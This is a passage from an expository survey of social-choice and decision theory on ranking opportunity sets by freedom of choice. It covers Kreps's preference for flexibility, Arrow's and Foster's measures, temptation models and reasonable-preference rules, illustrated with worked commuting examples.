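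*Some remarks on ranking opportunity sets and Arrow impossibility theorems* (Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester, 2005) showed that one of Dutta and Sen's axioms for these weighted rules is redundant and that their theorem on "Generalized Utilitarian rules", which add up the two criteria, is incorrect. One can still use a weighted sum, but that theorem does not justify it.

### When freedom means inclusion

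All of these rules measure freedom by the number of options. A more cautious approach could measure freedom by inclusion alone and use preferences to compare the menus that inclusion leaves unranked. In *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, Gravel (1994) examined Sen's suggestion that preferences should supplement a criterion of freedom in this way, and found that the resulting ranking is usually not transitive.

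A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a person accepts three conditions:

- Freedom: a menu ranks above any smaller menu it contains.
- Preference: if neither menu contains the other, the one with the better best option ranks higher, and they tie if the best option is the same.
- Transitivity, for ties as well as strict rankings.

Let A = {train, red car, blue car}, B = {train, red car} and C = {train, hopping}. The freedom condition implies A ≻ B. C is neither a subset nor a superset of A or B, because it includes hopping and lacks the red car. Since the train is also the best option in all three sets, A ~ C and C ~ B. Transitivity then implies A ~ B, which contradicts A ≻ B.

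Gravel showed, with some generality, that the ranking is transitive if and only if the person's preferences over the menus in question already include the criterion of freedom. This holds, for instance, when the only menus are {hopping}, {hopping, red car} and {hopping, red car, train}. Each larger menu also has a better best option, so a person who cares only about getting home well ranks the menus the same way. Freedom then has only instrumental value. The ranking can always be quasi-transitive, meaning that if one menu is strictly better than a second, and the second is strictly better than a third, then the first is strictly better than the third. Ties need not carry over in this way, and the earlier example violates only the transitivity of ties.

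The difficulty remains even when the ranking takes account of what the person picks from each menu. Gravel (1998), in an article also called *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice*, allowed preferences to cover pairs consisting of a menu and the option chosen from it. Taking the train when one could have driven can then be better than taking the train when one had to. But if the person takes the train whether the menu is A, B or C, the option chosen gives no reason to rank the three pairs differently, and inclusion ranks only A against B. Gravel found that transitivity leaves freedom with no intrinsic importance here either.

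Barberà and colleagues think the impossibility is less serious than it looks because it depends on the assumption that one menu offers more freedom than another only if it contains the other. They are right that the result comes mostly from this assumption. If we count options instead, A has three and B and C have two each, so A ≻ B ~ C and the contradiction disappears. A person could also leave A and C unranked instead of calling them equal. Gravel's result is a problem for someone who judges freedom by inclusion alone and still wants to rank every pair of menus.

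### Discarding the bad options

No rule yet delivers all three of Sen's verdicts. The November 2025 preprint by Fayard and colleagues comes close by treating each option as a list of scores on several dimensions of a person's life, such as nourishment and mobility, where a higher score is always better. One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Dominated options and exact duplicates add nothing to a menu.

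Fayard and colleagues illustrate this with a journey made by hopping on one leg, which adds nothing for a person who can already walk. Likewise, if the train is faster and less tiring than hopping, then {train, hopping} ~ {train}. If the train is faster but the red car is more private, neither dominates the other, so having the car as well as the train adds something. The blue car duplicates the red one unless a car's colour counts as a dimension of a person's life.

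Their measure compromises between valuing a menu only by its best option and valuing the availability of many equally good ones. It transforms the value of each point in the menu to the person with a "freedom-sensitivity function", then weights the points by the transformed values. Suppose the person values one possible life at 4 and another at 1. If the function squares the values, the better life contributes sixteen times as much as the other, and the measure moves towards ranking by the best option. If the function takes square roots, the better life contributes only twice as much, and the less valued lives matter more.

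Fayard and colleagues say that earlier measures by Gaertner and Xu, which also combined diversity with value, could fail to rise when a person gained a relevant option. The approach of Fayard and colleagues is meant to correct this, but it requires a good deal of information. The person must be able to put a value on every possible life under consideration, which Fayard and colleagues concede is a strong requirement. Someone also has to choose the function, and two people with the same menu and values may get different scores if they differ in how much they care about having a choice.

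### Preferences that adjust to the menu

Any ranking that relies on a person's own preferences can change when those preferences change, and people sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who can be a doctor or a farmer and would rather be a doctor. A new government bans every university that teaches medicine, and Bob then comes to prefer farming. His preference is adaptive, in Costella's sense, because he downgraded his best option as a result of losing it.

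Costella tests this on a rule by Puppe and Xu. The rule pools two menus, identifies the essential options in the pool, and ranks higher the menu that contains more of them. Suppose the essential options are those the person likes best. Before Bob adapts, only being a doctor is essential, so {doctor, farmer} has one essential option and {farmer} has none. Afterwards only farming is essential, so each menu has one. The rule therefore implies that the ban did not reduce Bob's freedom, but only because he has changed what he wants. Stoics and Buddhists have sometimes counted release from desire as a kind of freedom, but most philosophers who write on the subject think that a person cannot become freer in this way.

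Adaptation can also change how the tie-breaking rules rank Bob's menus. After he adapts, they still rank {doctor, farmer} above {farmer}, because it has more options. But suppose the government opens a coal mine when it closes the medical schools, so that Bob's menu becomes {farmer, miner}. Before he adapts, both tie-breaking rules rank {doctor, farmer} higher. After he adapts, farming is the best option on both menus and each has two options, so they tie.

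A common remedy is to use the preferences that a reasonable person in Bob's position might have. Costella argues that this is unnecessary and tries to solve the problem with Bob's own preferences, adaptive or not.

### Having something to reject

Her solution starts from an idea of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that people express what they care about by choosing. Choosing a career can only do this if the person could have turned it down for another. The question is therefore which unchosen options give a person something meaningful to reject. Costella says an option adds to the self-expressive value of a menu if and only if it meets three conditions in relation to the person's best option:

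- The person can compare the two, all things considered. Bob can compare being a doctor with being a farmer, but not with being the number nine.
- The person is not indifferent between them. Someone who would let a coin decide between an espresso and an Americano is not expressing anything by taking the espresso.
- The option is not "dominatedly worse", meaning worse by the light of every one of the person's concerns. Bob could never come to choose being beaten to death by weighing his concerns differently, so rejecting it expresses nothing that choosing a fulfilling life does not already express.

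Suppose Bob has two concerns, helping people and working outdoors. On a scale of ten, he rates being a doctor 8 for helping people and 2 for working outdoors, and farming 4 and 6. If he gives helping people three quarters of the weight, being a doctor scores 6.5 and farming 4.5. If the ban leads him to give it only a quarter, being a doctor scores 3.5 and farming 5.5. He now prefers farming, but being a doctor is still better for helping people, so farming does not dominate it. Both before and after he adapts, {doctor, farmer} has two essential options and {farmer} has one.

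Costella argues that, on all the main accounts of adaptive preferences, adaptation does not change how options rank on each separate concern. On Colburn's account, people who adapt change which aspects of the options they prioritize. On Elster's, they would still take the original option if it became available. If Costella is right, the ranking of opportunity sets does not depend on whether Bob has adapted.

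Costella's conditions also give Sen's three verdicts, provided the person finds hopping worse than the train in every respect and the red car better than the train in at least one. But the blue car is worse than the red car in colour and equal to it in speed and price, so it is not strictly worse by every concern, and under her definition it adds to M2. Costella excludes dominated options because no reweighing of concerns would make the person prefer them, and this is also true of the blue car. The definition needs to exclude options that are worse in some respects and better in none.

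Her treatment of indifference raises a more serious problem. Suppose Bob adapts only halfway and gives his two concerns equal weight. Being a doctor and being a farmer then both score 5, so he is indifferent between them. By Costella's second condition, being a doctor adds nothing to a menu that already has farming, so Bob loses no self-expressive value from the ban. If he adapts further, the option counts again. It is hard to see why Bob should lose something if he barely adapts or adapts fully, but nothing if he ends up exactly in between. Costella's definition of adaptation excludes this case because it requires him to end up strictly preferring farming, but the original worry applies just as much. She can say that a person who would toss a coin does not care about expressing himself through that choice, and that the lost option may matter to his freedom for some other reason, but then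 self-expressive value cannot be the whole measure.

The third condition also has a counterexample, which Costella discusses. Chris prefers noodles with tofu to steak on grounds of sustainability, animal welfare and taste, so steak is a dominated option for him. But he may value being able to refuse it as a stand against a society that eats meat. Costella answers that the steak would lose this value in a society without meat eaters. That is true, but she thereby concedes that a dominated option can add to self-expression in the society Chris lives in.

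Costella claims that her approach needs little information beyond the person's preferences, and none when those preferences are adaptive, because the accounts of adaptation guarantee that the lost option is not dominated. But an observer can rely on this guarantee only if they know that Bob has adapted. A man who had always thought farming better in every respect would report the same preference, yet being a doctor would not be essential for him. To tell the two men apart, the observer has to ask whether any of their concerns favours being a doctor, which requires a modest amount of information beyond a ranking of options.

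Costella concedes that her reply does not cover what she calls higher-order adaptation, in which oppression shapes the concerns themselves. Her example is a woman in a conservative society who judges a miniskirt worse than a long dress by every concern she has, because that society formed those concerns. The miniskirt is then dominatedly worse, and banning it does not reduce the self-expressive value of her menu. Costella rightly treats this as a separate phenomenon from Bob's, but it is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a freedom ranking to detect oppression, because the ranking stops reflecting the loss of an option once oppression has removed every concern that favored it.

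## Keeping options open for preferences one may come to have

Costella's Bob revised his preferences after the government had cut his menu. People can also know beforehand that their preferences may change, which gives them a reason to want a larger menu even if they care only about what they end up with. A person who plans to take the train tonight may find after work that they would rather drive. Economists call wanting a larger menu for this reason a preference for flexibility.

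The economist Tjalling Koopmans tried to formalize the idea in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), a discussion paper published in 1964. According to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the paper concerned people who want to leave open their later preference between different bundles of goods at the same date, or between different timings of the same goods. The theorem on which most later work rests came fifteen years after the paper's publication.

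### Kreps's theorem

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), Kreps considered a person who picks a menu now and picks an option from it later. He assumed that there are finitely many options, that the person's ranking of menus is complete and transitive, and that it meets two further conditions:

- Inclusion monotonicity: a menu ranks at least as high as every menu it contains.
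- Useless additions stay useless: if A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

If adding the blue car to {red car} makes no difference, for example, then adding it to {train, red car} must make no difference either. Kreps dropped the condition that gives the indirect-utility rule, so combining two menus may give a menu strictly better than either.

He proved that a ranking meets these conditions if and only if there is a finite list of possible future tastes, with a utility U(x, s) for each option x under each taste s, such that ranking menus by

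V(A) = the sum over all tastes s of max U(x, s), where x ranges over the options in A,

gives the same ranking. The person acts as if they expected to learn their taste after choosing the menu and then to take whatever suits that taste best.

Suppose that the person going home may be in a mood for reading or in a mood for driving, with these utilities:

| Mood | Train | Red car | Blue car | Hopping |
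|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Driving | 4 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

With M1 = {train, red car}, the person would take the train when in the mood to read and the red car when in the mood to drive, so M1 is worth 10 + 9.

| Menu | Best when reading | Best when driving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 = {train, red car} | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| M2 = {red car, blue car} | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| M3 = {train} | 10 | 4 | 14 |
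| M4 = {hopping} | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The order M1 ≻ M2 ≻ M3 ≻ M4 matches the number-first rule, but for a different reason. The blue car adds nothing to M2, because the red car is better in both moods, so {red car} alone is also worth 15. Adding hopping to the train adds no value either. The sum therefore agrees with all three of Sen's judgments and solves the problem of the two cars without anyone having to decide how similar they are.

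This approach gives up the assumption that the person has one fixed preference. Someone sure to be in the reading mood has the preferences assumed so far, which rank the train highest, and the sum reduces to the indirect-utility rule. Someone unsure of their mood who had to choose from M1 now would do best with the red car, worth 15 to the train's 14. M1 is worth 19 to them only because they can wait to choose until they know their mood.

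### From the ranking back to the tastes

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Enlarging a menu never lowers the best utility available under any taste. So if adding B to A leaves the total unchanged, it must leave the best utility unchanged under every taste, and adding B will still make no difference after C is added to the menu.

For the other direction, take the ranking of all fifteen menus that the two moods produce, and forget the utilities. Call a menu full if any further option would make it strictly better. There are six full menus, from best to worst:

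1. {train, red car, blue car, hopping}
2. {train, blue car, hopping}
3. {red car, blue car, hopping}
4. {train, hopping}
5. {blue car, hopping}
6. {hopping}

Any other menu can be made full, without changing its rank, by adding every option that makes no difference to it. Kreps's second condition guarantees that if each of these options makes no difference when added alone, adding them all makes no difference either.

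Now invent one taste for each full menu except the largest. Under this taste, everything outside the full menu is worth the same amount w, and everything inside it is worth nothing. A menu therefore loses w whenever it lies inside that full menu, and its total loss is the sum of these amounts over all the full menus that contain it. Going down the list, choose a larger total loss at each step, and let w make up whatever the full menus higher up have not already contributed. Since a full menu always ranks below any larger one, the amounts for the larger ones are already settled, and a big enough loss keeps w from being negative. The recipe works for any finite number of options. (Nehring (1999) obtains a simple proof of Kreps's result from a related technique, conjugate Möbius inversion.)

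With losses of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 for the five smaller menus, the amounts come to 2, 3, 2, 0 and 0. Three tastes are left:

| Taste | Train | Red car | Blue car | Hopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the red car will do | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the train will do | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either car will do | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The totals are 7 for M1, 4 for M2, 3 for M3 and 0 for M4, and all fifteen menus rank as they did with the two moods.

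The tastes are therefore part of an explanation of the ranking, and nobody observes them. Kreps's axioms concern only the choice between menus. A person who satisfies them may have two moods, or three, or may never have thought about moods. Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies, in which people cannot list what might happen but know that something might.

### Menus of lotteries

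In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) narrowed down the person's possible future tastes by using more information, namely preferences over menus of lotteries. They assume that the person will evaluate these lotteries, which deliver options with stated probabilities, by expected utility once the taste is known.

The two explanations above show how this helps. Suppose a person is offered {train, blue car} and asked whether they would like to add a coin toss between the train and the red car. If they have the two moods, the toss adds nothing, because it is worth 8 when reading and 6.5 when driving, while the menu already offers 10 and 8. If they have the three tastes, they would want the toss added, because it is worth 1 on an evening when only the red car will do, and the menu offers nothing for such an evening. Their answer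 therefore distinguishes the two explanations, which comparisons among the fifteen menus of plain options cannot do.

The central axiom, as Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022) describe it in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers*, is that a person is indifferent between a menu and the same menu with every lottery over its members added, because a lottery is never better than its best possible outcome, whatever the person's taste turns out to be. Dekel and colleagues prove that when the ranking includes menus of lotteries, the set of possible tastes is essentially unique, so the number of tastes measures how uncertain the person is about the future. Without lotteries the number is much less informative, although Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show how to bound it by breaking the ranking into simpler ones that involve no desire for flexibility.

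Uniqueness also gives the adding-up some meaning. In Kreps's setting, squaring the totals 19, 15, 14 and 1 would represent the ranking just as well, so it means nothing that the red car adds 5 to the train. Once lotteries are on the menus, Dekel and colleagues show that if one representation adds across tastes, all of them do in essence. (The theorems needed a repair. In a corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman, Rustichini and Sarver gave examples showing that two of the original axioms were too weak, and strengthened them.)

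Even when menus contain lotteries, a person's ranking of menus doesn't determine how likely they think each taste is. Suppose one person thinks the two moods equally likely, while another thinks the driving mood four times as likely as the other but cares a quarter as much about getting home well when in that mood. Their weighted totals are proportional for every menu, so they rank menus the same way. Sadowski (2009) makes this objection to the existing representations in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, and tries to recover the beliefs by letting the choice of menu depend on outside information that the person receives.

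### Arrow's measure of freedom

In *A Note on Freedom and Flexibility* (1995), which Foster describes, Arrow argued that "the notion of freedom must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences" and that a useful notion of freedom has to rank every pair of menus. He therefore measured the freedom in a menu by its expected indirect utility, which is the average utility of its best option under each possible preference, weighted by the probability of that preference. He simply assumed that these probabilities and utilities are available.

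If p is the probability of the reading mood, the scores are 9 + p for M1, 9 − 3p for M2, 4 + 6p for M3 and p for M4. M2 beats M3 when p is below 5/9 and loses to it when p is above 5/9. The order of the other five pairs never reverses, although M1 ties with M2 at p = 0 and with M3 at p = 1. The best-option-first and number-first rules disagree on whether two cars are better than one train, and here the answer depends on how sure the person is of wanting to read.

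Foster shows that counting options is also a special case. Let the utility of an option be the number of options it beats or equals, and let every possible order of preference be equally likely. With four ways home, the utilities are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some unknown order. Any single option is then worth 2.5 on average, and the better of any two is worth 3⅓ on average. M1 therefore ties with M2, and M3 with M4, as under the cardinality rule. This argument for counting is far easier to understand than the axioms of Pattanaik and Xu, but it requires the person to think they are as likely to prefer hopping to the train as the train to hopping. Foster rightly regards this assumption as unrealistic.

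His own example is a film-goer called Kamala, who is equally likely to want dancing or fights on a given night. One film has five more dance scenes than fight scenes, a second has equal numbers, and a third has three more fight scenes than dance scenes. She values a film at the number of scenes of the kind she wants that night minus the number of the other kind. Each film alone is worth 0 on average, because its values on the two kinds of night cancel out. The first and third films together are worth 4, the average of the 5 she gets from the first when she wants dancing and the 3 she gets from the third when she wants fights.

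| Menu | Without the balanced film | With the balanced film |
|---|---|---|
| Dance film | 0 | 2.5 |
| Fight film | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The balanced film adds a different amount to each of two menus that tie, so Arrow's measure violates strong independence.

The value of keeping options open depends on when Kamala chooses as well as on her uncertainty. If she has to book a film before she knows what kind of night it is, having both the dance film and the fight film is worth no more than having either alone. Sen adds that in this case she might care about safety. If she judges each film by its value on its worst night, the balanced film scores 0 and the others score −5 and −3, so adding it to the other two now improves the menu.

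Arrow's measure requires agreement on the probabilities and utilities, which a government comparing its citizens' freedom would struggle to get. A more serious worry is that the freedom it measures disappears as people become certain of their preferences. A commuter with p = 1 scores 10 with both M1 and M3, so by this measure, taking the car away does not reduce their freedom. Arrow could answer that a person who is certain has lost nothing of use, but this is the indirect-utility rule again, and Foster's example of Jill counts against it here too.

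### Can a ranking show that freedom has value in itself?

A person who ranks {train, red car} above {train} may value having a choice, or may only be unsure what they will want. Barberà and colleagues add a third explanation, that the person fears the train won't run.

Kreps's theorem makes the difficulty worse than this example suggests. If a ranking always puts a larger menu strictly above any menu it contains, no addition is useless. The condition on useless additions then holds automatically, and the theorem yields a list of possible future tastes that would produce the ranking. The counting, best-option-first and number-first rules all rank menus this way, although the argument for them had nothing to do with uncertainty. Someone who counts options because they love choice can therefore have the same ranking as someone who has no idea what they will want.

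Explaining the ranking of {train, hopping} above {train} by possible future tastes requires a taste under which hopping beats the train, and such a taste may be hard to believe. If the person plainly has no such taste and expects the trains to run, something else explains the ranking, possibly the value of choice itself. But this conclusion relies on knowledge about the person that the ranking doesn't contain.

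Lotteries provide a partial test. Somebody who thinks more options are always better will welcome a coin toss between the train and the red car on a menu that already has both. No expected-utility taste can account for that. Passing the test proves little, though. Consider a commuter who will certainly be in the reading mood, but who thinks a menu gives more freedom if it would also serve somebody in the driving mood. They might add up both rows of the table of moods for that reason, and arrive at 19, 15, 14 and 1. Every comparison, with or without lotteries, would come out as it does for the person who is unsure. (Several writers have used Kreps's theorem in just this way, reading the tastes as ones that a reasonable person might have.)

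Kreps's theorem shows that the rankings of people who want larger menus are compatible with uncertainty about their tastes, but it gives no reason to think that these people are uncertain. Someone who believes that freedom has intrinsic value can no longer cite such rankings as evidence, though the theorem is not an objection to their view. To tell whether a person values freedom for itself or is unsure of their tastes, an observer has to find out what the person expects to want, or arrange a choice in which they cannot be in doubt about it, as some laboratory experiments try to do.

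Arrow seems to have seen the flexibility reading as the better account of freedom, but not the final one. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), a comment on Sen's work, he points out difficulties in the existing ways of treating freedom as a value to be weighed against outcomes, then supports the flexibility reading only "mildly".

### When a larger menu is worse

Everything so far assumes that an extra option does no harm, but people sometimes avoid a restaurant because of what is on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch. At that point she prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but she knows that she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime, so she would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve one.

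In place of inclusion monotonicity they use an axiom called set betweenness:

if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

Pooling two menus, A and B, gives a menu no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. This is because an option the person doesn't choose can only hurt her, by tempting her, and only the most tempting option matters. If her choice from the pooled menu is in A, she could have chosen it from A alone with no more temptation, so A is at least as good as the pooled menu. If the most tempting option is in B, she could choose from the pooled menu whatever she would have chosen from B and suffer no more from temptation, so the pooled menu is at least as good as B.

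Like Dekel and colleagues, they rank menus of lotteries. They add completeness and transitivity, a continuity condition, and a version of the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and prove that a ranking meets all these axioms if and only if it follows the formula

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the options in A. The commitment utility u measures how good an option is when it is the only one. The temptation utility v measures how strongly it tempts. At lunchtime she picks the option with the highest u + v, and the difference between the largest v on the menu and the v of her choice is what self-control costs her.

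Give a salad a commitment utility of 5 and a temptation utility of 0, and give a burger 2 and 2.

- {salad} is worth 5 + 0 − 0 = 5.
- {burger} is worth 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.
- {salad, burger} is worth 5 − 2 = 3, since the salad's 5 + 0 beats the burger's 2 + 2 and the largest temptation is 2.

So she eats the salad from both menus that contain it, but with the larger one, the effort of resisting the burger lowers the menu's value by 2. If the burger's temptation rises to 4, the burger scores 6 against the salad's 5, so she gives in, and {salad, burger} is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as {burger}. Gul and Pesendorfer also cover a limiting case in which she cannot resist and always takes the most tempting item.

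Both utilities can be inferred from her morning ranking, as Kreps's tastes can, but the inference is easier to follow. Her ranking of single-option menus gives u, and menus that pair the salad with different temptations give v. If {salad, pizza} is worth 4, then having to resist the pizza lowers the menu's value by 1, so the pizza tempts her half as much as the burger.

An older tradition, which began with Robert Strotz in the 1950s, treats a person at lunchtime as having different preferences from the same person in the morning. Removing a tempting burger from the lunch menu then helps her morning self and harms her lunchtime self, so it isn't a clear improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences stay the same all day. The burger is a burden to her even when she refuses it, so removing it makes her better off.

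Set betweenness conflicts with a preference for flexibility. With the two moods, {train} is worth 14, {red car} is worth 15, and the two together are worth 19, but under set betweenness the union cannot rank above {red car}. If a ranking satisfies both set betweenness and inclusion monotonicity, then A ≽ B implies both A ≽ A ∪ B and A ∪ B ≽ A, so A ~ A ∪ B. This is Kreps's condition for the indirect-utility rule, the economists' default, which therefore describes a person who feels neither uncertainty nor temptation.

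Most people presumably want both flexibility and commitment. A diner may want salad and soup on the menu because she doesn't know which she will fancy, but want the burger left off. The 2001 framework of Dekel and colleagues accommodates such preferences by allowing some future contingencies to create a desire for commitment. Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka (2025), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a similar mixture in a principal who leaves a decision to a biased agent. The principal wants a small menu to limit the damage from the bias, and a large one so that the agent can respond to later information.

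Set betweenness is also restrictive as an account of temptation alone. If resisting the burger lowers a menu's value by 1, resisting a cake does the same, and the reductions add up, then {salad, burger} and {salad, cake} are worth 4 each, and the menu with all three is worth 3. Set betweenness fails because the larger menu is worth less than either smaller one. Gul and Pesendorfer mention such cases and exclude them to stay close to the standard model. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the axiom excludes too much.

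The main lesson of the salad and burger example for the study of freedom is that a person may not rank menus by how much freedom they offer. Removing the burger gives the diner a better lunch, which she may welcome even if she regrets having less choice. Suppose she values having a choice at 1, whatever the options are. Then {salad, burger} is worth 4 to her instead of 3, and she still prefers {salad}. If she values having a choice at 2, the two menus tie, just as they would for someone who cares only about the best option and is not tempted by the burger.

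## Preferences a reasonable person might have

Arrow's measure gives no weight to an option that the chooser is certain never to want. Jones and Sugden had already proposed in 1982 that an option adds to a person's freedom if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would want it most, even if the chooser doesn't want it now or expect to want it later. A car adds to the freedom of a commuter who always takes the train, because a reasonable person with the same journey might prefer to drive.

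To apply the idea, one needs a reference set of preferences, which here means a collection of orderings that a reasonable person might have. For the journey home, suppose it contains only two:

- The reader likes to read on the way, and ranks the options train, red car, blue car, hopping.
- The driver likes to drive, and ranks them red car, blue car, train, hopping.

These are the orderings of the two moods, but they now belong to two imaginary people.

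### Significant and insignificant options

Jones and Sugden's idea amounts to two principles:

- Significant options: if some reasonable person would choose x over everything on menu A, then A ∪ {x} ≻ A.
- Insignificant options: if no reasonable person would choose x from A ∪ {x}, then A ∪ {x} ~ A.

Both sound right, and so does the no-choice axiom, but no transitive ranking satisfies all three. Suppose every reasonable person prefers the train to hopping. Then:

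1. {train, hopping} ~ {train}, because hopping is insignificant.
2. {train} ~ {hopping}, by the no-choice axiom.
3. {train, hopping} ≻ {hopping}, because the train is significant.

By transitivity, the first two lines give {train, hopping} ~ {hopping}, which contradicts the third.

Sugden's explanation is that adding an obviously best option can leave a person with less to decide. Suppose someone can go home by tram, bus or coach, and reasonable people disagree about which is best. The city then opens an express train that every reasonable person prefers to all three. The traveller now has a better journey but nothing left to decide. Someone measuring how much a person has to decide should therefore give up the principle about significant options, while someone measuring how good the person's opportunities are should keep it and give up the no-choice axiom, as Sen does. In *More on Preference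 and Freedom*, Romero-Medina (1998) gives another reason for Sen's approach. He compares a person whose only book is a telephone directory with a person whose only book is one that a reasonable reader might have picked from all the books ever written. Neither has a choice, but he thinks the second person has more freedom.

### Agreement among reasonable people

Foster's rule keeps both principles and drops the no-choice axiom. He first set it out in a 1993 paper, later issued as *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010). Menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if, for every preference in the reference set, the best option on A is at least as good as the best on B. It offers strictly more if A's best option is also strictly better for at least one of those preferences. Foster mainly has in mind preferences the chooser may turn out to have, but he notes that other interpretations fit the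 formal results equally well.

In the table, a menu's score is the number of ways home that its best option beats or equals.

| Menu | Reader's score | Driver's score | Options the menu covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 = {train, red car} | 4 | 4 | All four |
| M2 = {red car, blue car} | 3 | 4 | Red car, blue car, hopping |
| M3 = {train} | 4 | 2 | Train, hopping |
| M4 = {hopping} | 1 | 1 | Hopping |

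The reader and the driver agree on every pair except M2 and M3, which the unanimity rule leaves unranked. M2 and M3 were also the only pair whose order under Arrow's measure depended on the probability of the reading mood. Foster shows that, in general, one menu does at least as well as another under Arrow's measure for all probabilities exactly when the unanimity rule ranks it at least as high.

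Preference orderings can unanimously rank one menu above another even if they disagree about every pair of options. Suppose that Kamala, Foster's film-goer, ranks four films one way on dance nights and in exactly the reverse order on fight nights. Both orderings still rank the menu with the most dance-heavy and the most fight-heavy film above the menu with the other two, because the first menu contains her favourite for either kind of night.

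Sen proposed a stricter rule, under which A must contain a single option that everyone in the reference set finds at least as good as everything on B to rank at least as high as B. This rule cannot compare Kamala's two menus. It cannot even rank M1 as at least as free as itself, because the driver prefers the red car to the train and the reader prefers the train to the red car. Foster thinks the rule suits a person who must choose before learning which preference is theirs. That reason doesn't apply when the preferences belong to other reasonable people.

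To complete his unanimity rule, Foster counts the options a menu covers, which he calls its effective opportunity set. A menu covers an option if everyone in the reference set finds something on the menu at least as good. M1 covers four options, M2 three, M3 two and M4 one, so M1 ≻ M2 ≻ M3 ≻ M4. This count never contradicts the unanimity rule. If the reference set contains a single ordering, both the unanimity rule and the count become the indirect-utility rule. If it contains every possible ordering, a menu covers only its own options, so unanimity becomes inclusion and the count becomes the cardinality rule. The indirect-utility and cardinality rules are therefore extreme cases of Foster's count.

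But the count, like Dutta and Sen's weighted rules, depends on options that neither menu contains. Suppose the railway also runs two slower services, which the reader and the driver both rank just below the train. M3 now covers four options, namely the train, both slower services and hopping. M2 still covers three, because the reader prefers the slower services to either car. M3 therefore moves ahead of M2, although neither menu has changed.

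### Counting what reasonable people would choose

Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, also rely on the preferences that a reasonable person in the agent's situation might have, but they count options on the menu itself. They characterize two rules:

- The favourites rule counts the options on a menu that at least one reasonable person would choose from it.
- The challengers rule compares two menus by counting the favourites on each that at least one reasonable person would still choose if they were added to the other menu.

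Under the favourites rule, M1 scores 2, because the reader would choose the train and the driver would choose the red car. M2 scores 1, because both people prefer the red car to the blue one. M3 and M4 also score 1, so M1 ≻ M2 ~ M3 ~ M4. This rule satisfies the no-choice axiom but violates the principle about significant options. When the city opens the express train, the traveller's score falls from 3 to 1. That may be right as a measure of how much the traveller has to decide, but it implies that the city could increase the traveller's freedom by closing the express line.

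The challengers rule avoids this. No reasonable person would hop if they could take the train, so M4 scores 0 against M3, while M3 scores 1 against M4. The whole ranking is M1 ≻ M2 ~ M3 ≻ M4.

Romero-Medina objects that both rules count options nobody would choose if every option were available. Suppose the only conceivable options are life in prison, beheading, hanging and the electric chair, and every reasonable person would choose prison. Reasonable people might still differ if they had to choose a form of execution. Under the favourites rule, a person who may choose among all three executions therefore has more freedom than one who may choose only between hanging and the chair. By the same rule, both have more freedom than a person who can choose between prison and execution.

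Romero-Medina's own rule counts only the options that some reasonable person would choose from everything conceivable, so both menus of executions score zero. In the running example, only the train and the red car count, so the rule gives the same ranking as the challengers rule.

He acknowledges that under his rule, if all children want the same toy for Christmas, a menu with every other toy offers no more freedom than no toys at all. He replies that reasonable people will usually want many different things. In case they don't, he also offers a version that breaks ties by striking out everyone's favourite and counting again. For example, if every reasonable person would rather go home by helicopter, all four menus score zero, but striking out the helicopter restores the earlier ranking. This version is more sensible, but it brings back the problem with the executions, because striking out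 life in prison makes the person with three ways to die count as freer again.

### Essential options

All these rules start with a reference set and work out which options matter. Puppe went the other way in *An axiomatic approach to Preference for freedom of choice* (1996). He started with the freedom ranking and called an option essential to a menu if removing it leaves a menu with strictly less freedom:

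x is essential in A if and only if A ≻ A − {x}.

The red car is essential in M1 if M1 ≻ M3. This definition does not use preferences or reasonable people, so somebody who counts options can apply it too, and will find that every option is essential.

Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, ask what a ranking of menus reveals about preferences. They compare two menus only when one contains the other, and they assume inclusion monotonicity and contraction consistency. Contraction consistency means that if adding an option improves a menu, adding it also improves any part of that menu. For example, if a bicycle is worth having in addition to the train and the car, it must also be worth having in addition to the train alone.

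By Kreps's theorem, any ranking that meets these conditions matches some family of preferences. A larger menu ranks strictly above a smaller one inside it exactly when, under at least one of these preferences, something in the larger menu is better than everything in the smaller one. An option is therefore essential exactly when at least one of these preferences ranks it strictly above everything else on the menu. This is Jones and Sugden's test of significance, but Nehring and Puppe derive it from the two conditions instead of assuming it.

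Their result also shows why options cannot have fixed weights. Suppose a traveller's options might include an old car, a new car, a tram or an express train. Everyone prefers the new car to the old one and the express to the tram, but people disagree about whether to drive. The old car adds something to {express train} but nothing to {new car}, and the tram adds something to {new car} but nothing to {express train}. So neither has a fixed value that can be added to any menu, as strong independence would require.

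The theorem does not show that the preferences in the family are those of reasonable people. Nehring and Puppe allow them to be future tastes, different points of view that a person holds at once, or any preferences that count as legitimate, even ones the person will certainly never have. To help separate these readings, they suggest the condition that an ordering between two possible orderings should also be possible. This is natural if "possible" means reasonable, since a compromise between two reasonable views should be reasonable. It is less natural if "possible" means probable, because a person may expect to be in one of two moods and never in between.

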